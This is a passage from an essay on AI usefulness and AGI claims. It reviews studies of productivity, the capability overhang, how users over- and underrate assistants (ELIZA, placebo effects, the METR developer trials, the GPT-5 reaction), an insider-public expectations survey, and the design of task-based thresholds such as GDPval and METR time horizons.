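In an earlier working paper from the same project, Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues (2025) found that buyers' demand for intelligence varied widely across applications. *State of AI* (2026), a study of 100 trillion tokens on OpenRouter, describes a market in which light tasks go to cheap, fast models while businesses pay high prices for models that handle critical tasks. The same customer may want the cheapest model for sorting emails and the best available for checking a contract. These buyers are mostly firms and developers, however, so their choices are only indirect evidence about people who use an assistant at home.

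### What a handled request can still gain

*Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (Merali, 2025) tested whether better models improve work that weaker models can already help with. More than 500 consultants, data analysts and managers did tasks from their own professions, such as revising a report or analysing an experiment. Merali randomly gave each person one of 13 models or no AI. A task paid $15, or $30 if an experienced professional graded the result at least 5 out of 7.

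Each year of model progress cut the time people took by about 8%, or two minutes on a 25-minute task, but did not improve the quality of their work. On tasks that required no outside tools, people with AI averaged about 4.35 for quality whichever model they had, compared with 3.52 for people without AI.

Merali also had the models do these tasks alone, and the results weaken the apparent support for the sufficiency argument on quality. The models' grades rose by about half a point for every tenfold increase in the computing power used to train them, and the best models averaged more than 6. People who had the strongest models made good drafts worse. Their average was below the 5 needed for the bonus, so many of them would have earned more by submitting the draft unchanged, but they did not recognise that it was better.

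The experiment used a plain chat interface and tasks of 20 to 60 minutes, so it can't show what better models add to longer projects or to work with agents. It is still evidence against the claim that better models add nothing to requests that current models already handle. Users finished sooner with better models, and could have had better results as well. Answers to factual questions can also improve even when users are satisfied, since someone who is content with a wrong answer would still benefit from a correct one.

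### How requests change with capability

People tend to ask for what they expect to work, so the mix of requests depends on what assistants can already do. A pocket calculator meets nearly every request people make of it, because they only ask it for calculations. A system can therefore succeed at most of the requests it gets and still have very limited ability. Christensen's hard disks are a similar case. Few desktop buyers in 1988 wanted room for thousands of photographs, because few people had digital photographs, and a disk that seemed excessively large then would be too small to be useful now.

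Image requests are a recent example. Image use rose by more than 50% within weeks of the release of ChatGPT Images 2.0 in April 2026, according to an OpenAI post quoted in LatestLY's *ChatGPT Images 2.0 Usage Surges 50%* (2026). In August, OpenAI reported that multimedia was ChatGPT's fastest-growing use, accounting for 7.8% of messages worldwide and more than 10% in Brazil and Colombia.

The new image model can't account for the whole increase, because multimedia's share had been rising since the start of the year. Some of the first surge was probably curiosity. But people's need for pictures is unlikely to have jumped by half in a few weeks. More likely, better results led people to ask for pictures they would not have bothered with before. Usage data from March would have shown little sign of that demand.

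Work requests are changing as well. OpenAI's *Enterprise signals* reports that between February and the summer of 2026, the number of employees at business customers who used Codex each week grew 108-fold in legal work and 41-fold in both sales and recruiting, compared with fivefold in engineering. Those multiples may start from very small numbers, but a lawyer who has an agent find documents, edit them and save the results is asking for something that a chat window alone could not provide.

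### Rare requests and benefits nobody asked for

Counting requests gives each one the same weight. Suppose someone makes 1,000 requests, of which 999 would save a minute each and one is about a symptom that needs urgent treatment. An assistant that handled everything except the symptom would have a success rate of 99.9%, but it would have failed on the request that mattered most. Anyone designing a test of AI must likewise decide how much each task should count.

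Prices provide the nearest evidence of how unevenly value is spread across requests. *State of AI* found that buyers used expensive models heavily for critical work even though cheaper ones were available, so they must have expected a better answer to be worth the extra cost. This shows that counting requests is a poor way to measure value, though it doesn't show how much of an ordinary person's benefit comes from a few important requests.

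People can also benefit from AI work they never requested. Someone who uses ChatGPT only for recipes might one day take a drug AI helped to discover. Merali estimates that better models could raise American productivity by about 20% over a decade, but adds that the gain could be substantially higher if AI speeds up research. Kording's argument implies a limit on how quickly such gains can arrive, because even an excellent drug candidate has to go through trials.

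Most users will never ask an assistant for a new theory in physics, so their chat histories can't show what they would gain if full AGI produced one. This is the most serious weakness in the argument that meeting today's requests is enough.

### The capability overhang

OpenAI argues that most people use far too little of what its models can do, and calls this gap the capability overhang. *Ending the Capability Overhang* (2026) describes the gap in terms of how people use AI tools, while *AI for self empowerment* (2026), which OpenAI also published in January, describes it in terms of the value people get from them. These can differ, because someone could use a model heavily and get little from it.

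OpenAI estimated how deeply people use ChatGPT by counting reasoning tokens, which a model generates as it works through a problem before answering. It compared only subscribers to ChatGPT Plus, the $20-a-month plan, so that everyone had the same access to reasoning models. "Power users", at the 95th percentile, used seven times as much reasoning as the median subscriber, and almost three times as much per message. The average OpenAI employee used 15 times as much as the typical subscriber.

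OpenAI also found that, among monthly active users of ChatGPT Enterprise, its plan for large organisations, 19% had never used data analysis, 14% had never used reasoning and 12% had never used search.

Reasoning tokens are a weak proxy for the overhang. They measure how much work a model does on a question, and a long chain of reasoning can still end in a wrong answer. More importantly, the sevenfold figure compares power users with typical users, so it doesn't show what the model could do for either group. OpenAI calls the measure "an imperfect proxy" for this reason. Heavy users of almost anything use several times as much as the median user. The gap doesn't show that typical users need more reasoning, because power users may have harder problems, or more of them.

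Using Plus subscribers could bias the estimate in either direction. OpenAI notes that they may be keener users than most people, especially in poorer countries, where $20 is a larger share of income. But the comparison leaves out subscribers to the more expensive Pro plan, who include some of the most advanced users.

The figures on unused features are easier to interpret, though they also have an innocent explanation. Some employees have no data to analyse, and all but 19% had tried the feature at least once. OpenAI also cites a survey of 9,000 workers in which those who used more of the advanced features reported saving more time. The features may have caused the savings, but people whose jobs suit AI would probably both use more features and save more time.

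The gap in AI use between companies is growing quickly. In January 2026, firms in the top 10% for AI use generated 2.6 times as many output tokens per active user as firms near the middle. By June the ratio had risen to 8.3. OpenAI chooses the top firms each month by the same measure it then compares, which guarantees a gap but doesn't explain why it widened. Agents probably explain much of the growth, since they produce far more text than chats do and by June accounted for 64% of enterprise customers' output tokens. OpenAI acknowledges that longer responses aren't necessarily more valuable. The comparison is therefore good evidence that some firms delegate much more work to AI than others, but it doesn't reliably show how much they gain from it.

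### Evans's objection

Fidji Simo, then OpenAI's head of products, wrote in *Closing the capability gap between frontier AI and everyday use in 2026* that AI models can do far more than most people experience day to day. She presented closing this overhang as the company's main task for the year. The Decoder's *AI industry finds its 2026 narrative* noted that Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, had made a similar argument, and summarised the shared message as users being the bottleneck.

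In *How will OpenAI compete?*, the technology analyst Benedict Evans replied that talk of a "capability gap" seemed like a way to avoid admitting that ChatGPT lacked clear product-market fit, which a product has when it meets a need well enough that people keep using it. Evans noted that only 5% of ChatGPT's users paid, and that 80% had sent fewer than 1,000 messages in 2025, an average of less than three a day. He argued that if someone can't think of anything to do with ChatGPT this week, a better model may not change that. The person may not know what to type into an empty box, or a chatbot may be the wrong kind of product for their needs.

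This is a good reply to anyone who blames users for the gap, but it doesn't show that there is no gap. A model that could do a job still has that ability even if the chat window makes it hard to ask for. Simo's remedies were also largely changes to the product, including better memory, links to other services and help that arrives before the user asks for it. By August, OpenAI was writing that agents had "increasingly found product-market fit" with office workers since the start of the year. In saying so, OpenAI partly conceded Evans's point about the earlier products.

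Evans's view gives the sufficiency argument only limited support. He doubts a better model alone would do much for occasional users, but he doesn't claim they already have everything they need. Light use could mean people need little from AI or that the product serves them badly, and it's impossible to tell which from a count of messages.

### Two faulty inferences

User satisfaction does not show that AGI has arrived, because users try only the tasks they think of and expect to work, which leaves most of the range of human ability untested. Thousands of good recipes and emails do not show whether a system could learn a new job over several weeks, something Legg said the models of 2025 were weak at. Everyday success is still relevant, because a system that handles such varied requests is not narrow AI, and one that failed at most of them would be a poor candidate even for weak AGI.

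Models can also keep improving while their usefulness to current customers levels off, so progress hasn't necessarily stopped when users notice no change. In August 2025, Futurism quoted the AI critic Gary Marcus as saying that he didn't hear many companies call 2025 models much more useful than 2024 models, even though the newer ones did better on benchmarks. That may have been a fair report of what companies were saying, but in Merali's experiment, the quality of people's work stayed flat across models even as the models' own work got much better.

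Chatbot Arena voters rejected both answers in 19.4% of comparisons in May 2023 and 20.6% in August 2024, although the later models were much stronger. Chen and colleagues conclude that the voters had become harder to please.

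## How expectations change what users think a system can do

A user's impression of an AI system depends on the user's expectations as well as what the system did. Rising expectations can make people harder to please, as seems to have happened with Chatbot Arena's voters. A common claim is that high expectations have the opposite effect and make people see abilities that AI does not have. Experiments support this claim in several situations, but people also underrate AI systems, so no single correction works for every impression.

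### Reading a mind into fluent text

In 1966 Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at MIT, published a program called ELIZA that held typed conversations. Its best-known script imitated a psychotherapist. ELIZA searched each message for keywords and turned the user's words into a reply. If someone typed "I am unhappy", a rule for "I am" could produce "How long have you been unhappy?" If it found no keyword, it used a neutral remark such as "Please go on". It stored no facts about unhappiness or anything else.

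Weizenbaum's secretary had watched him work on ELIZA for months, yet after a few exchanges with it she asked him to leave the room. In *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976), he wrote that short exposure to a simple program could cause "powerful delusional thinking in quite normal people". People now call the habit of reading understanding into a computer's words "the ELIZA effect". Weizenbaum's evidence was anecdotal, and he had chosen a setting, psychotherapy, that helped the program. A therapist who hears about a boat trip can reply "Tell me about boats", and the patient will assume the therapist has a good reason for asking.

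Fluency is a poor guide to which of an assistant's answers are right, even though fluent answers from today's assistants often come with real ability. A person who explains a point of law smoothly has usually studied some law, so listeners learn to take a smooth explanation as a sign of knowledge. But a language model can explain a wrong answer as smoothly as a right one.

Readers naturally take a model's written reasoning as an account of how it reached its conclusion, and they can be similarly misled when that account is convincing but wrong. *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts* (2025) reports a test in which 80 participants answered 50 multiple-choice questions about which steps in 30 reasoning texts had influenced other steps. Nobody got more than half right, and neither a technical education nor frequent use of AI helped.

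### Generalizing from one answer to another

Nobody can test an assistant on everything, so users see some answers and guess about the rest. *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* (Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan, 2024) studied how people make these guesses. Participants estimated how likely a language model was to answer a question correctly. They then saw how a model had answered a different question and could revise their estimate. The researchers collected 18,972 of these before-and-after judgments, on questions from 79 tasks ranging from school subjects and law to logic puzzles.

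For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, seeing the model's answer to one did not change anyone's estimate of whether it would get the other right. When people did revise their estimates, the changes would mostly have made sense if a human had given the answers. For example, a wrong answer in chemistry made them doubt the model on metabolism, but a right answer about a television sitcom did not affect their view of its arithmetic. People were also more likely to revise their estimates after a wrong answer than after a right one, with average chances of 46% and 32% in a statistical model fitted to the survey.

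In *Large language models don't behave like people*, MIT's account of the research, Rambachan explains that guessing what a language model can do from its earlier answers fails because these models do not have human patterns of expertise. Llama-2 70B, a model from 2023, solved a problem about consumer spending but got a basic sum wrong. It also tracked players swapping positions in one football puzzle but failed a nearly identical one. People who saw the correct answers became more confident that it would answer the questions it then failed.

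Users' expectations can make a more capable model riskier to use. Suppose model A can do arithmetic but no calculus, while model B can do arithmetic and multivariable calculus but fails at simpler single-variable calculus. A user has ten questions of each of the three types. After seeing A fail at calculus, the user gives it only the arithmetic questions and gets ten right answers. After seeing B succeed at multivariable calculus, the user assumes it can also do the simpler kind, gives it all 30 questions, and gets 20 right answers and ten wrong ones. Whether the user is worse off with B depends on how much harm the wrong answers do.

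Vafa and colleagues built the harm of relying on wrong answers into their score. If *b* is a person's confidence that the model will answer correctly, and *y* is 1 when it does and 0 when it doesn't, each judgment earns *yb* + α(1 − *y*)(1 − *b*), where α is the weight on wrong answers. They divide the total by the highest possible total, so scores run from 0 to 1. A person who gives wrong answers the weight α should rely on the model only if *b* is at least α/(1 + α), which is 50% when α is 1 and 99% when α is 99.

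At the 50% threshold, GPT-4 had the best score of eight models, 0.569. At 99% it had the worst, 0.379, while Alpaca, a much weaker model, scored 0.392. Vafa and colleagues conclude that stronger models can create false confidence when mistakes have serious consequences. But the gap of 0.013 is small, and it comes from 500 sampled pairs of questions and a model of people's beliefs, not from people choosing when to use AI. The scores themselves are more informative than the ranking. At the 99% threshold, the score depends almost entirely on how much people doubt wrong answers. A score near 0.38 means people gave those answers roughly a 60% chance of being right, as they did for all eight models.

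People also tend to assume that what is hard for them is hard for AI. Bnaya Dreyfuss and Raphaël Raux call this "human projection" in *Human Learning about AI* (2024). The registered plan for their mathematics experiment, *Human learning about AI performance* (Raux, 2023), describes paying participants to solve multiple-choice questions from standardized tests and to predict whether others would get them right. ChatGPT's results on the study's questions did not correlate with how hard people found them. Participants still relied heavily on human difficulty to predict its results, and kept doing so after seeing many of its answers.

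Dreyfuss and Raux found that this habit could lead people to use AI too much or too little. People may trust a model to add up a column of expenses after seeing it solve an olympiad problem, or never ask it about olympiad problems after seeing it miscount the letters in a word. Overuse fell when the researchers made the AI seem less human.

An earlier study, *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (2023), found a related error. Participants expected an AI's abilities to be correlated, even after seeing evidence that they weren't. They also overestimated how well the AI would do compared with themselves. Today's assistants are strong at some tasks and weak at others, so a user who makes this mistake could overrate an assistant's weak skills and underrate its strong ones from the same few answers.

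### How people react to surprising errors

If people judge AI by human standards, they should rate it lower for failing at an easy task than for failing at a hard one. *How humans evaluate AI systems for person detection in automatic train operation* (2025) reports three experiments in which participants watched an AI try to spot people near railway tracks. When the AI missed someone, participants rated it about 30 points lower, even if the person was barely visible. The rating fell by about 12 more points if a human would easily have seen the person. Participants rated the AI no higher for finding fifteen people, a harder task, than for finding one.

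*Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (Anthis, Cha and colleagues, 2026) tested whether such errors also change what people do. The 577 American participants watched a tool attempt ten diagrams and fail on one, three or five of them. Some participants saw it fail on the simplest diagrams and others on the most complex. They could then bid to use the tool on a new diagram, and earned 50 cents if it succeeded.

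More errors led to lower bids, which averaged 27 cents after one error, 24 after three and 21 after five. Whether the errors were on easy or hard diagrams made little difference. Bids averaged 23 cents for easy diagrams and 25 for hard ones, a gap that could easily be chance. In a questionnaire, however, errors on easy diagrams lowered people's general expectations of AI slightly more than errors on hard ones did.

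The two studies' results are compatible, because a silly mistake may lower someone's opinion of a system without changing how much they use it, especially if the pattern of errors is easy to notice, as in the diagram experiment. Anthis and colleagues cite the calculator as a tool that nobody finds humanlike but everybody knows when to use. If people call an assistant "stupid", that is therefore weak evidence of how well it serves them.

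### Longer explanations and the confidence gap

Users usually don't see how confident a model is in its answer. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) tested how well people can judge a model's answers without this information. A language model assigns a probability to each answer it could give, and these probabilities are a fairly good guide to whether the chosen answer is right. Participants saw each question with the model's answer and explanation, but not the probability, and estimated how likely the answer was to be correct. The main experiments had 301 participants in total and used answers from GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and a small version of GPT-4o.

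One study compared how well people and AI models could tell the models' right answers from their wrong ones. It used the area under the curve (AUC), which is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer gets a higher confidence rating than a randomly chosen wrong one. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. The models' own probabilities scored between 0.75 and 0.78, while people who read the models' ordinary explanations scored about 0.59 or 0.60. The explanations conveyed little of the information in the models' probabilities about which answers to trust.

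In a further experiment, the researchers had the models write explanations of different lengths that sounded sure, somewhat sure or unsure. The long explanations had a median length of 64 to 115 words, depending on the model, and the short ones 24 to 34. The briefest replies gave only the answer and a statement of confidence, in about nine words. People trusted long explanations more than short ones, and short ones more than the nine-word replies. But they were no better at telling right answers from wrong ones with long explanations (0.54) than with the nine-word replies (0.57).

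People also overestimated how often the models answered the multiple-choice questions correctly. The choice of questions may partly explain this. Steyvers and colleagues deliberately included many on which the models were unsure, and GPT-3.5 got only 55% of its set right, so a participant who expected ordinary questions would have been too confident. The AUC results are harder to explain this way, because people and models were given the same questions.

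When the researchers counted only the cases where the model's wording matched its real confidence, people were noticeably better at spotting wrong answers. Part of what looks like gullibility is therefore a fault in how assistants communicate. The participants also had little knowledge of their own to rely on. When they overruled the model on multiple-choice questions, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of those questions.

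### Placebo effects

A patient who takes a sugar pill may feel better because they expect to. Kosch, Welsch and colleagues looked for the same effect with AI in *The Placebo Effect of Artificial Intelligence in Human-Computer Interaction* (2022). They gave 369 people word puzzles online. They told one group that an AI would watch them through a webcam and choose puzzles to suit them, and another that the AI would adjust the difficulty according to their mistakes. A third group expected no help. No group got any help, and the puzzles were equally hard for everyone.

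Both groups who believed in the AI expected to do better, but there was no significant difference in errors. In a second experiment, 100 people did the puzzles with and without the supposed webcam AI. They rated their performance higher with the AI, although their error rates again did not differ significantly. Using the fake system did not correct their belief in it. People could not easily tell how they would have done without help, so they had nothing to check the researchers' claims against.

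Telling people that an AI is bad may not remove the effect. In *AI enhances our performance, I have no doubt*, Kloft, Welsch and colleagues (2023) asked people to tell letters apart on a screen. They told some participants that an AI would adapt the display to help them, and others that it would hinder them. Again, there was no AI. Participants expected to do well whichever description they had heard, and took in information faster when they thought an AI was present. A replication confirmed that the negative description did not lower expectations.

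These experiments show that a user's sense of having done better is unreliable without a comparison. This applies to much office work, where people rarely do the same task both with and without AI. The experiments used simple tasks and imaginary helpers, so they can't show how much of people's satisfaction with a real assistant is placebo.

### Developers who felt faster

A well-known case of people misjudging how AI affected their work comes from METR, a nonprofit that measures the abilities of AI systems. In early 2025 it recruited 16 experienced programmers to work on open-source projects they knew well. The programmers listed 246 real tasks, and METR randomly decided for each one whether they could use AI. They expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they thought it had cut their time by 20%. Tasks actually took 19% longer with AI (95% confidence interval: 2% to 39%).

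The 19% figure comes from a small group of experts using early-2025 tools, though people still quote it as if it described AI coding tools in general. METR's February update (METR, 2026) describes a larger experiment that began in August 2025, with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. The ten developers who had taken part in the first trial finished about 18% faster with AI (confidence interval from 38% faster to 9% slower). The 47 new recruits were about 4% faster (15% faster to 9% slower). Both intervals include zero.

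METR thinks the new figures are probably too low. More developers refused to take part because they did not want to do half their work without AI. Between 30% and 50% of participants held back some tasks for the same reason, so the experiment tended to miss the work on which AI helped most. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably made recruitment harder. Some developers ran several AI agents at once or did other work while an agent was busy, which made it hard to measure how long a task took.

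Developers seem to have had some idea of which tasks AI would speed up more, even if the size of the benefit was hard to judge. TFD (2026), in *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, reanalysed the data and estimated a speedup of 6% overall, but 12% on tasks that developers had predicted would go substantially faster with AI.

Self-reported gains have become very large. In a survey published in May, METR (2026) found that the median respondent thought AI tools made them three times as fast. Looking back to March 2025, respondents estimated that AI had already made their work 1.3 times as valuable. The trial measured speed rather than value, and in different people, so it doesn't disprove that estimate. But it covered the same months, and its participants were sure AI had sped them up even though METR found no speedup.

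METR's own staff reported smaller gains than any other group in the survey. METR suspects this is because they had its earlier findings in mind. If so, knowing about the bias may make people more cautious. Another possibility is that AI helps less with METR's kind of work.

People misjudge the quality of their work with AI as well as its speed. PsyPost describes a study in which people who took a reasoning test with AI overestimated their scores, and strong and weak performers did so by similar amounts. The AI scored higher alone than people did with its help, because they sometimes took its bad advice and rejected its good advice.

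### Why solved problems stop counting

People also underrate AI, partly because of the "AI effect", the tendency to stop regarding a task as a sign of intelligence once a machine can do it. Douglas Hofstadter, in *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979), credits the computer scientist Larry Tesler with saying that AI is whatever hasn't been done yet. Route planning, speech recognition and chess once counted as AI problems, but most people now think of them as ordinary software.

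Weizenbaum's 1966 paper on ELIZA argued that a program can seem marvellous until someone explains in plain language how it works, after which the observer sees it as a curiosity rather than as intelligent. Weizenbaum hoped his paper would have this effect on readers' view of ELIZA. The same person can therefore overrate a program before hearing how it works and dismiss it afterwards.

In *The AI Effect* (2023), Erik Santoro and Benoît Monin report that people who had read about advances in AI rated the qualities that machines seem to lack as more essential to being human. This finding concerns what people value and does not show that they misjudge what AI can do. It could still affect arguments about AGI if people change the list of things a machine must do to count as AGI every time a machine does one of them.

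Sometimes, though, it is right to change the list. Hofstadter predicted in the same book that a program able to beat anyone at chess would have to be generally intelligent, and might get bored with chess. In 1997 Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, and could do nothing else. It played chess without the other abilities that go with it in people, so its victory was weaker evidence of general intelligence than Hofstadter had expected. This doesn't mean that Deep Blue was bad at chess, or that no later machine's success at anything could count as evidence of general intelligence.

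### The reaction to GPT-5

When OpenAI launched GPT-5 on 7 August 2025, its chief executive, Sam Altman, said that using it felt like talking to an expert with a PhD in any subject. Many users were disappointed. They posted examples of its simple mistakes and complained that OpenAI had taken away GPT-4o, whose manner they preferred. Altman said the next day that the software that chose between GPT-5's fast and slower reasoning versions had failed for part of the launch, and that this had made the model seem much less capable. OpenAI soon gave paying subscribers GPT-4o back.

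Some commentators took the launch of GPT-5 as a sign that progress was running out. Within a week, *The New Yorker* had published an essay by the computer scientist Cal Newport titled "What If A.I. Doesn't Get Much Better Than This?" GPT-5 was a modest step up from o3, a reasoning model OpenAI had released in April, but a much bigger step up from GPT-4, which came out in March 2023. The new number led people to expect a jump as large as the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4, but users had already seen most of the improvement since GPT-4 in the models OpenAI released in between.

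Later models contradicted the talk of a plateau within months. In October 2025, Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, described the enthusiasm for coding agents as exaggerated, but by late January 2026 he was writing about a sudden shift in what they could do. Around the same time, METR had trouble finding developers who would work without AI. The Navier–Stokes proof and the other recent results that Genewein and colleagues list are also hard to reconcile with a halt in August 2025. The disappointed users were not wrong about what they saw, but they mistakenly treated one launch as a measure of the trend.

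### Judging AI by an old or free model

Many people have never used the best models available. Three days after the launch, Altman wrote that the share of free users who used a reasoning model on a given day had risen from under 1% to 7%, and the share of Plus subscribers from 7% to 24%. OpenAI had been selling reasoning models for most of a year by then, but most free users' idea of what ChatGPT could do was still based on GPT-4o.

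An opinion can also go out of date without the person noticing. Someone who asked for a piece of legal research in 2023, got invented cases and never tried again may remember this accurately, but it is little evidence of what current models can do. Citing the METR slowdown today has the same problem, as does citing the experiments on confidence and generalization described above, most of which used models from 2022 to 2024. The experiments' findings about people will probably hold for longer than their findings about how often models are wrong.

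### When a humbler description helps

Describing an AI agent modestly can lead users to rate it more highly. In *Conceptual Metaphors Impact Perceptions of Human-AI Collaboration* (2020), Pranav Khadpe and colleagues had 260 people chat with what appeared to be an AI agent. Hidden human operators wrote the replies, without knowing how the researchers had introduced the agent. Some participants heard it compared to a person of low competence and others to a person of high competence. Those who heard the humbler description gave better ratings afterwards and were more willing to use the agent again. The placebo studies suggest the opposite approach, that a company should praise its product as much as possible, since people who expect help feel helped.

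In a further study, people were more eager to try an agent that sounded competent, which is why companies might still boast. But a grand description may attract users who then leave because the product falls short.

Whether praise raises or lowers users' opinions of a system probably depends on how easily they can judge the results. Kosch and colleagues describe an experiment in which good reviews raised people's ratings of a video game if they enjoyed it, but lowered them if the game was poor. In the word-puzzle experiments, participants saw no failure that contradicted what they had been told about the AI, so they kept believing it. When a chatbot misses the point of a question, users can see immediately that it falls short of its advertising. If so, high expectations would tend to raise opinions of an assistant's medical advice, which users can rarely check, and lower opinions of its pictures,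 which they can judge at a glance.

### What insiders and the public expect

If using AI all day led people to overrate it, employees of an AI company should rate current systems higher than the public does. In *The AI expectations gap*, Sacher, Cotter and colleagues (2026) put mostly the same questions to 10,980 American adults and 1,334 Anthropic employees in August 2026. They asked when AI would be able to do each of eight tasks, from routine emails to a discovery worthy of a Nobel Prize, as well as a skilled professional.

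Anthropic employees and the public largely agreed about what AI could already do, especially on the harder tasks. According to TecnoAndroid's *Anthropic, il 91% dello staff vede un’IA da Nobel entro il 2030*, about a quarter of each group thought that AI could already design, carry out and publish a scientific study. But employees expected faster progress. About nine in ten thought AI would be able to do this by 2027, compared with 38% of the public, and 91% expected a Nobel-level discovery from AI by 2030, compared with 39% of the public.

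Agreement between the groups doesn't mean either is right. It also hides wide disagreement within each group. If a quarter of Anthropic's staff think AI can already run a scientific study, most of their colleagues don't, even though they have access to the same models. They may interpret publishing a study "as well as a professional" differently, and this kind of ambiguity also makes people disagree about AGI.

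IT之家's *Anthropic 内部调查* gives some reasons why Anthropic's employees and the American public have different expectations of future AI. The employees have bigger budgets for AI tools and often try models before release, while more Americans outside the company do manual or service work. Among the public, people who used AI regularly at work also expected more of it. TecnoAndroid reports that 56% of them thought AI would manage at least seven of the eight tasks by 2030, compared with 28% of those who had never used it. Use may raise expectations, or people who expect a lot from AI may be more likely to use it.

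Anthropic's staff have an obvious interest in believing that AI will improve quickly, and the company has an interest in saying so. The two surveys also differed in method. According to a Korean summary, *2030년까지 AI의 발전 기대에 대한 차이 연구* (2026), the public could answer "don't know", while staff could only skip a question. Depending on the question, 12% to 21% of the public chose "don't know", and the researchers excluded them. Counting them lowers the share who expect a Nobel-level discovery from 39% to between 31% and 34% of all adults. Public opinion may also be changing. When the polling firm Morning Consult repeated the survey in September, the 39% figure had risen to 44%, according to NDTV's *AI Insiders Far More Bullish Than Public On Nobel-Level Discovery*.

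The survey therefore gives little evidence that heavy users overestimate what AI can do now. It does show how much a statement about AI can depend on whether it refers to the present or the future. Someone who says "AI can do scientific research" might mean a system they have used or one they expect to exist next year.

### How to check one's own impression

A user can correct for much of this with a small test on their own work. Before the assistant starts, the user chooses about 20 real tasks, including some that seem too hard, and writes down for each what would count as success and how likely it is. Suppose the forecasts average 90% and the assistant succeeds at 14 of the 20 tasks, or 70%. The user has overrated it by 20 percentage points on these tasks. Twenty tasks is a small sample, so the result fits a true success rate anywhere from about 48% to 85%, but that range still excludes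 90%. The user can also check whether the assistant did best on the tasks with the highest forecasts. If it did, the user knows where the assistant is strong and has only overestimated how strong it is.

The person who marks the results should not know which ones came from AI. A colleague can remove the names, even out the formatting and mix the assistant's work with work by people. For factual questions, looking up the answer before reading the assistant's explanation helps, because a long explanation raises confidence whether or not it is right. To measure time saved, users can toss a coin for each task to decide whether to use AI, and time everything, including the checking and correcting. If they leave out the tasks they would hate to do by hand, a problem in METR's second trial, they will underestimate how much time AI saves them.

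Each successful task then needs to be rerun with a few small changes, such as different names and numbers, a different order of facts, or an added detail that doesn't matter. Llama-2's two football puzzles show why one success is not enough. Both easier and harder versions are worth trying, since tasks that people find easy are not always easy for a model.

Finally, users can judge progress more reliably if they record every attempt, including those that needed a second prompt and those they gave up on. People remember a striking error more easily than a less obvious one that took ten minutes to fix. The record should also include the date, the exact model, the subscription plan and any tools the model could use. A user who had kept such a record since GPT-4 could have judged GPT-5 by running the same 20 tasks again, without relying on Altman's description or other people's disappointment.

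## How to set and run a task-based threshold

A user who tries an assistant on 20 tasks from their own job learns how well it does that job. A claim about AGI covers far more than one job, so it needs a bigger test with rules others can inspect. One option is a task-based threshold, which a system passes by doing a stated share of a stated set of tasks to a stated standard.

These tests descend from the "employment test" that the computer scientist Nils Nilsson proposed in 2005 in *Human-Level Artificial Intelligence? Be Serious!* Nilsson wanted to measure progress by the fraction of paid human jobs that machines could do acceptably. He hoped researchers would build general systems that could learn one job after another, instead of writing a separate program for each. The AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) lists his test among many proposals, none of which is generally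 accepted among researchers.

Nilsson left most of the details open, and OpenAI's charter definition, "most economically valuable work", is no more specific. Anyone running such a test has to choose the tasks and their weights, decide what counts as success and how often the system must achieve it, and limit the help and money it can use.

### Which tasks, and where they come from

For GDPval, released in September 2025, OpenAI chose 44 occupations whose work is mostly digital from the nine sectors that contribute most to US GDP. Experienced professionals then wrote 1,320 tasks based on things they had produced at work, an average of 30 per occupation.

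The Remote Labor Index is based on freelance work. Ren, Hausenloy and colleagues (2025), from the Center for AI Safety and the company Scale AI, built it because AI was improving quickly on tests of knowledge and reasoning, but nobody knew how much of that improvement would carry over into paid work. Epoch AI's *Remote Labor Index* describes 240 projects that took professionals more than 6,000 hours, in 23 fields including architecture, video animation and game development. The Decoder reports that the projects were worth about $144,000 in total, so the average project took at least 25 hours and cost about $600.

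METR's tests mostly cover software. In January, METR (2026) expanded them to 228 tasks, 31 of which would take a person eight hours or more. METR measures the length of many tasks by having skilled people do them and taking the typical time of those who succeed. It estimates the length of others, especially the longest.

Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, picked their tasks by hand for a bet they made in December 2024. By the end of 2027, AI would have to do at least eight of these ten things:

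- follow a new film, and discuss its plot and characters;
- do the same for a new novel;
- write short biographies without inventing facts;
- learn the basics of almost any new video game within hours;
- write persuasive legal briefs without inventing cases;
- write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a plain-language description;
- turn any published mathematical proof into a form a computer can check;
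- write a book good enough for a Pulitzer Prize;
- write a screenplay good enough for an Oscar;
- make a scientific discovery worthy of a Nobel Prize.

| Test | Example of a task | What counts as success |
|---|---|---|
| GDPval | Write a nursing care plan | Work that a professional rates as good as an expert's, or better |
| Remote Labor Index | Redesign an engagement ring around a different stone | Work that a client would accept, at least as good as the professional's |
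| METR | Fix bugs in a small Python library | A correct result, usually according to a scoring program |
| Marcus and Brundage | Summarise a new film without giving away the ending | Eight of the ten tasks, each to its own standard |

Each result applies only to the kind of work the tasks came from. METR (2026) warns that time horizons differ by orders of magnitude between kinds of task. They are 40 to 100 times shorter for visual computer use than for software, partly because models are poor at processing images. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a horizon of only about two minutes for making coffee in the real world. The claim that "AI can do 12-hour tasks" therefore means little unless it specifies that the tasks are in software.

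The tasks also have to be a fair sample. If the people who build a test collect the examples that come to mind, they will probably over-represent work that is easy to describe. A better method is to draw tasks at random from a full list, such as every job a firm completed last year. The draw has to happen before anyone sees how the system does.

### How much each task counts

Suppose an assistant receives 100 requests, of which 80 are simple and 20 are complex. It completes 76 of the simple requests (95%) and 8 of the complex ones (40%), so its overall score is 84%.

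Now suppose a complex request is worth ten simple ones. The simple requests are worth 80 points and the complex ones 200, for a total of 280. The assistant earns 76 + 80 = 156 points, or 56%. With a threshold of 80%, the same work would pass under the first rule and fail under the second.

Weights also change how large an improvement looks. If the next model succeeds at 60% of the complex requests and does no better on the simple ones, the score by count rises from 84% to 88%, while the weighted score rises from 56% to 70%.

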